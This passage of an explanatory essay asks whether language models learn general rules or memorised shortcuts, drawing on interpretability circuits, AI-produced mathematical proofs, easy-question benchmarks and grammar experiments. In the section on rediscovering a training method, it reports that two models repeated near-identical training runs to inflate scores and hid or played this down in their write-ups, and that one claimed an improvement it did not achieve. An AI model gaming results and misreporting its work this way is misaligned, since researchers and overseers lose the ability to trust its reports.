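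The two descriptions may partly concern the same units. A unit that receives a wave of period 10 and is active only near the wave's peak will look like a heuristic for one particular last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark could model the inputs of individual units with the same circles and line. Whether the units form one organised computation or a loose collection remains in dispute. Either way, a unit that responds to sums ending in 5 is a partial rule, because it applies to 1,000 of the 10,000 problems.

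Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, consider such mixtures typical. They use the term "principled understanding" only when a compact circuit connects facts that a model would otherwise have to memorise. In their view, these circuits coexist with memorised text and crude heuristics, so it is useful to ask which mechanism handles a given task. They add that this affects how far people can trust a model, since people can't tell from a correct answer which mechanism produced it.

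### Heads that replace tokens with variables

An ordinary induction head matches a token with an earlier copy of the same token. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a circuit in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 that does something similar with abstract variables. Suppose the prompt contains "lip mat lip", then "cup pen cup", then "fox jar", and the model has to continue it. The circuit has three stages:

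1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within each example. They represent "lip" and "cup" as the variable A because these words come first and return in third place, and "mat" and "pen" as B.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads continue the sequence of variables. Both complete examples run A, B, A, so the next variable is A.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the token that A stands for in the current example, which is "fox".

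The circuit works without stored facts about foxes or jars. Its first stage makes the kind of comparison that Boix-Adserà and colleagues used to prove that transformers can handle unseen symbols. Their theorem covered only patterns that occur in the training data, but this circuit takes the pattern from the prompt, so it may also work for some patterns absent from the training data.

These heads can also develop without human text. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that transformers trained from scratch on a task of this kind developed symbol abstraction heads. These transformers reproduced only some of the features seen in pretrained models, and they applied the rule to the new example by rotating internal vectors. The researchers trained them directly on the task, so the result doesn't show how much of the same ability in Llama 3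 comes from its training text. Finding the heads in transformers also doesn't show that attention is necessary, since Tong and Pehlevan's fully connected networks learned to compare new symbols too.

Language models also form representations of particular things. Beckmann and Queloz discuss one in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, that becomes active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When Anthropic's researchers fixed the representation's activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it described itself as the bridge. This shows that the representation affects the output, which a linear probe alone could not have shown. But a model can represent an object without having learned a relation. A probe could also recover the force from the orbit transformer, yet that model failed to use the law of gravity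 on new tasks.

### Unsolved mathematics and easy questions

All these circuits come from models that are at least two years old. Researchers have not published comparable circuits for the strongest current models, so the main evidence about them is their behaviour.

Language models have solved, or helped people solve, mathematical problems whose answers nobody had written down, so they could not have retrieved those answers from a table. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 with the help of internal Claude models. In the few months before the essay, AI systems, or people with heavy AI help, had solved dozens of open problems.

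On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company posed about 4,000 problems to its model, which fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, which a system might find by trying many candidates. Most are general proofs, and 42% of the 372 come with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

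An original proof can consist largely of familiar parts. A favourite technique of the mathematician Roman Sauer replaces a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding this technique, and two published papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The model didn't have to invent the technique, but it had evidently learned it as a rule that it could apply to new cases.

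Success rates depend heavily on the model and the conditions. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tested five publicly available models on 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. The models had a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (about 3%), and the other four models solved none. OpenAI's own success rate was about 9%, but it used a different model and different problems, so the two rates are hard to compare.

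Even the best models are inconsistent on some much easier questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) put together 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family.

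This could be a sign of lookup tables, which work on one wording and fail on the next, but random errors could also produce it. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors spread at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. When allowed several tries, the same five models succeeded at least once in every family, so they seem to have the necessary ability but apply it unreliably.

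Visual perception also accounts for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped far less there than it did with text. A model can have a correct rule for counting and still give the wrong number if it misreads the picture. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries, so the questions aren't a random sample of easy ones.

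### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a third test, in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a better way of training language models. No proof checker can confirm results in this field. For comparison, the group used SDPO, a recent method invented by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access.

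OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by reusing older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement, although it claimed one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, so that a lucky run would make a useless method look good, and hid or played down the repetition in their write-ups.

Epoch AI then tried newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, while Claude Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original paper's results, and neither did Claude Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text. So a description of the method helped, at least in Astra's case, but the models also had trouble carrying out the experiments.

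This evidence covers one invention and a handful of models, and models have improved quickly, but the contrast with mathematics is still useful. If each attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts will produce at least one correct proof 99.3% of the time, and the proof checker Lean can identify it. If a system instead repeats a noisy training run 500 times and keeps the best score, that score mostly reflects luck. A proof therefore shows what a model can do with search and checking, which may be far better than what it does on a typical attempt.

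### Human text as a source of explanations

The orbit transformer was trained only on positions, so it could have learned Newton's law only by inferring it from them. A language model is trained on textbooks that state the law, derive it and apply it to tides, falling apples and pairs of stars. Predicting the next word in these textbooks requires answering many different questions about the same law, so ordinary next-word training directly rewards learning how the law explains these phenomena.

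This could explain much of the difference between the orbit transformer and current language models without any difference in architecture. Sauer's technique and Astra's reconstruction of SDPO both fit this explanation. People had already worked out and published both ideas.

Yet a model can repeat an explanation without computing with it. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, as schools teach, but they had found that it used two parallel paths instead. It had learned the explanation from text and developed the method while being trained to predict. The three language models that failed to fill in the forces in Vafa and colleagues' test had surely also seen Newton's law many times in training.

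Human explanations aren't always necessary either. The small transformers that developed symbol abstraction heads were trained without text, as was Wang and colleagues' network, which inferred people's unstated ages from comparisons. But these networks trained on many examples of a narrow task, where inferring the hidden quantity was the best way to predict the answers. Neither result shows that a network could find a law like Newton's this way.

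It is hard to tell how much of any one proof came from the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum proposed by the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, the solution is already in the training data and the model reproduces it. Towards the other end, the model combines known results in ways that would count as research if a person did it. To place a proof on this spectrum, an outsider would have to search the literature for every step, and even then couldn't be sure which papers the model was trained on.

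### The training objective and the structure of sentences

The best evidence that the training objective matters comes from grammar. Two rules can turn the training sentence "My dog does chase the cats that do run" into the question "Does my dog chase the cats that do run?" The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary. For "My dog who doesn't bark does run", the linear rule gives "Doesn't my dog who bark does run?", and the hierarchical rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't bark run?"

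In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on data that fit both a linear rule and a hierarchical one. They then tested the networks on sentences where only the hierarchical rule works, so a network scores 100% if it follows that rule and 0% if it follows the linear one. They compared five training objectives on five tasks, including forming questions in English and German and turning active sentences into passive ones.

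All the objectives led to nearly perfect scores on ordinary test sentences. Only language modelling, which predicts every token from the ones before it, gave high scores on the hierarchical test in all five tasks. It averaged about 76% on English questions and on changing verb tense, and in every task some random seeds reached 100%.

The most telling comparison is with prefix language modelling, which can use the same network and sentences but has a loss that counts only errors in predicting the output (the question), not the input (the statement). It did much worse than full language modelling on English questions. Ahuja and colleagues varied the number of layers from 2 to 16, the heads per layer from 2 to 32 and the embedding size from 64 to 1,024. The best result for any objective other than language modelling was 60%, from a 12-layer network with the prefix objective. For this task, which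 errors the loss counted mattered more than any of these changes in size. But on German questions and passive sentences, the prefix objective did as well as full language modelling.

A plausible reason is that predicting the statement itself requires grammar. To choose between "does" and "do" after "My dog who likes the cats", a network has to find the subject of the sentence, and the hierarchical rule depends on the same skill. Ahuja and colleagues offer a related explanation based on simplicity. For one of their tasks, they wrote grammars of both kinds and compared how well each balanced brevity against fit to the data. Transformers tended to generalise hierarchically on data sets where the hierarchical grammar achieved the better balance. This is a correlation, but it agrees with the compression argument of Goldblum and colleagues.

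Removing selected attention heads from these networks uncovered one subnetwork that followed the hierarchical rule and another that followed the linear one. Both subnetworks persisted throughout training, whichever rule the whole network followed.

The orbit transformer also had to predict every position in its sequences, but this full next-token prediction was not enough for it to learn the intended rule. The result differs from language because predicting a sentence well requires its grammatical structure, whereas predicting an orbit around one sun requires only an ellipse. Training a model to predict more tokens helps it learn the rule a researcher has in mind only if that rule also helps to predict the additional tokens.

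### Scale, reinforcement learning and tools

Current systems are also larger than the small transformers in these experiments and are trained on more data. More data make lookup less efficient, as the experiments on grokking and Markov chains showed. But scale didn't help Wang and colleagues' networks to chain facts that had appeared only separately in training.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts and rewards those that succeed, for instance by reaching the right answer to a maths problem. This could change which rules the model learns. In Reizinger and colleagues' experiment, next-token training did not determine how the networks would continue unfamiliar strings. In reinforcement learning, the model produces sequences that no person wrote, and the reward applies to those too.

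Tools move part of the work out of the network. A model that runs a short program to add 36 and 59 doesn't need to represent numbers on circles or store a table of sums. Writing out the reasoning has a similar effect, and gives a transformer some of the advantages of a looped or recurrent network without changing its layers. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's 372 results took very roughly one to 20 million tokens. A success that takes so many tokens reflects the whole procedure, and a single pass through the network might show much less ability.

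### Observations that could separate the causes

Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change one factor and hold the others fixed:

| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Train two designs on the same text with the same objective and computation | One applies rules to new cases that the other misses, even at equal loss |
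| Human explanations | Remove all statements of a law from the text but keep examples of it | The model can no longer answer new kinds of question about the law |
| Objective | Leave the loss out for chosen tokens | The rule is lost although the network still sees the same text |
| Reinforcement learning | Test one model before and after it, without tools and with equally long answers | Only the later version succeeds on problems unlike those it practised |
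| Tools and search | Allow one attempt and no tools | Most of the success disappears |

Researchers have done some of this on a small scale. Ahuja and colleagues changed the objective, and the comparisons of looped models and of memory modules such as Engram changed the architecture. The largest gap is in the second row. A direct test would add textbook mechanics to the orbit transformer's training data, in a form that connects the words to the coordinates, and then repeat the force test with a second sun. If the network then used Newton's law, and an identical network trained without the textbooks did not, the text would be the cause.

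Changing one factor at a time can also miss interactions between factors. Attention might help a model apply an explanation it has read but give it little help in finding one in raw data. Architecture would then have a large effect in language models and a small one in the orbit experiment, and neither estimate would hold in general.

Outsiders can't run most of these tests on the strongest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published full descriptions of their current architectures, training data or reinforcement learning. Their models may well contain looped layers, separate memories or altered attention, and experiments suggest that such changes can affect reasoning and recall differently. A proof produced by one of these models is therefore weak evidence about the original 2017 transformer or any particular part of it.

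The models behind the proofs are even less accessible, because Anthropic and OpenAI have kept many of them internal. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the 372 results. For the rest, readers can check the proof but can't see how much guidance the prompt contained or which approaches failed first. The companies could make the effect of architecture much clearer by publishing comparisons of models that differ only in architecture, even if those models are much smaller than the ones they sell.
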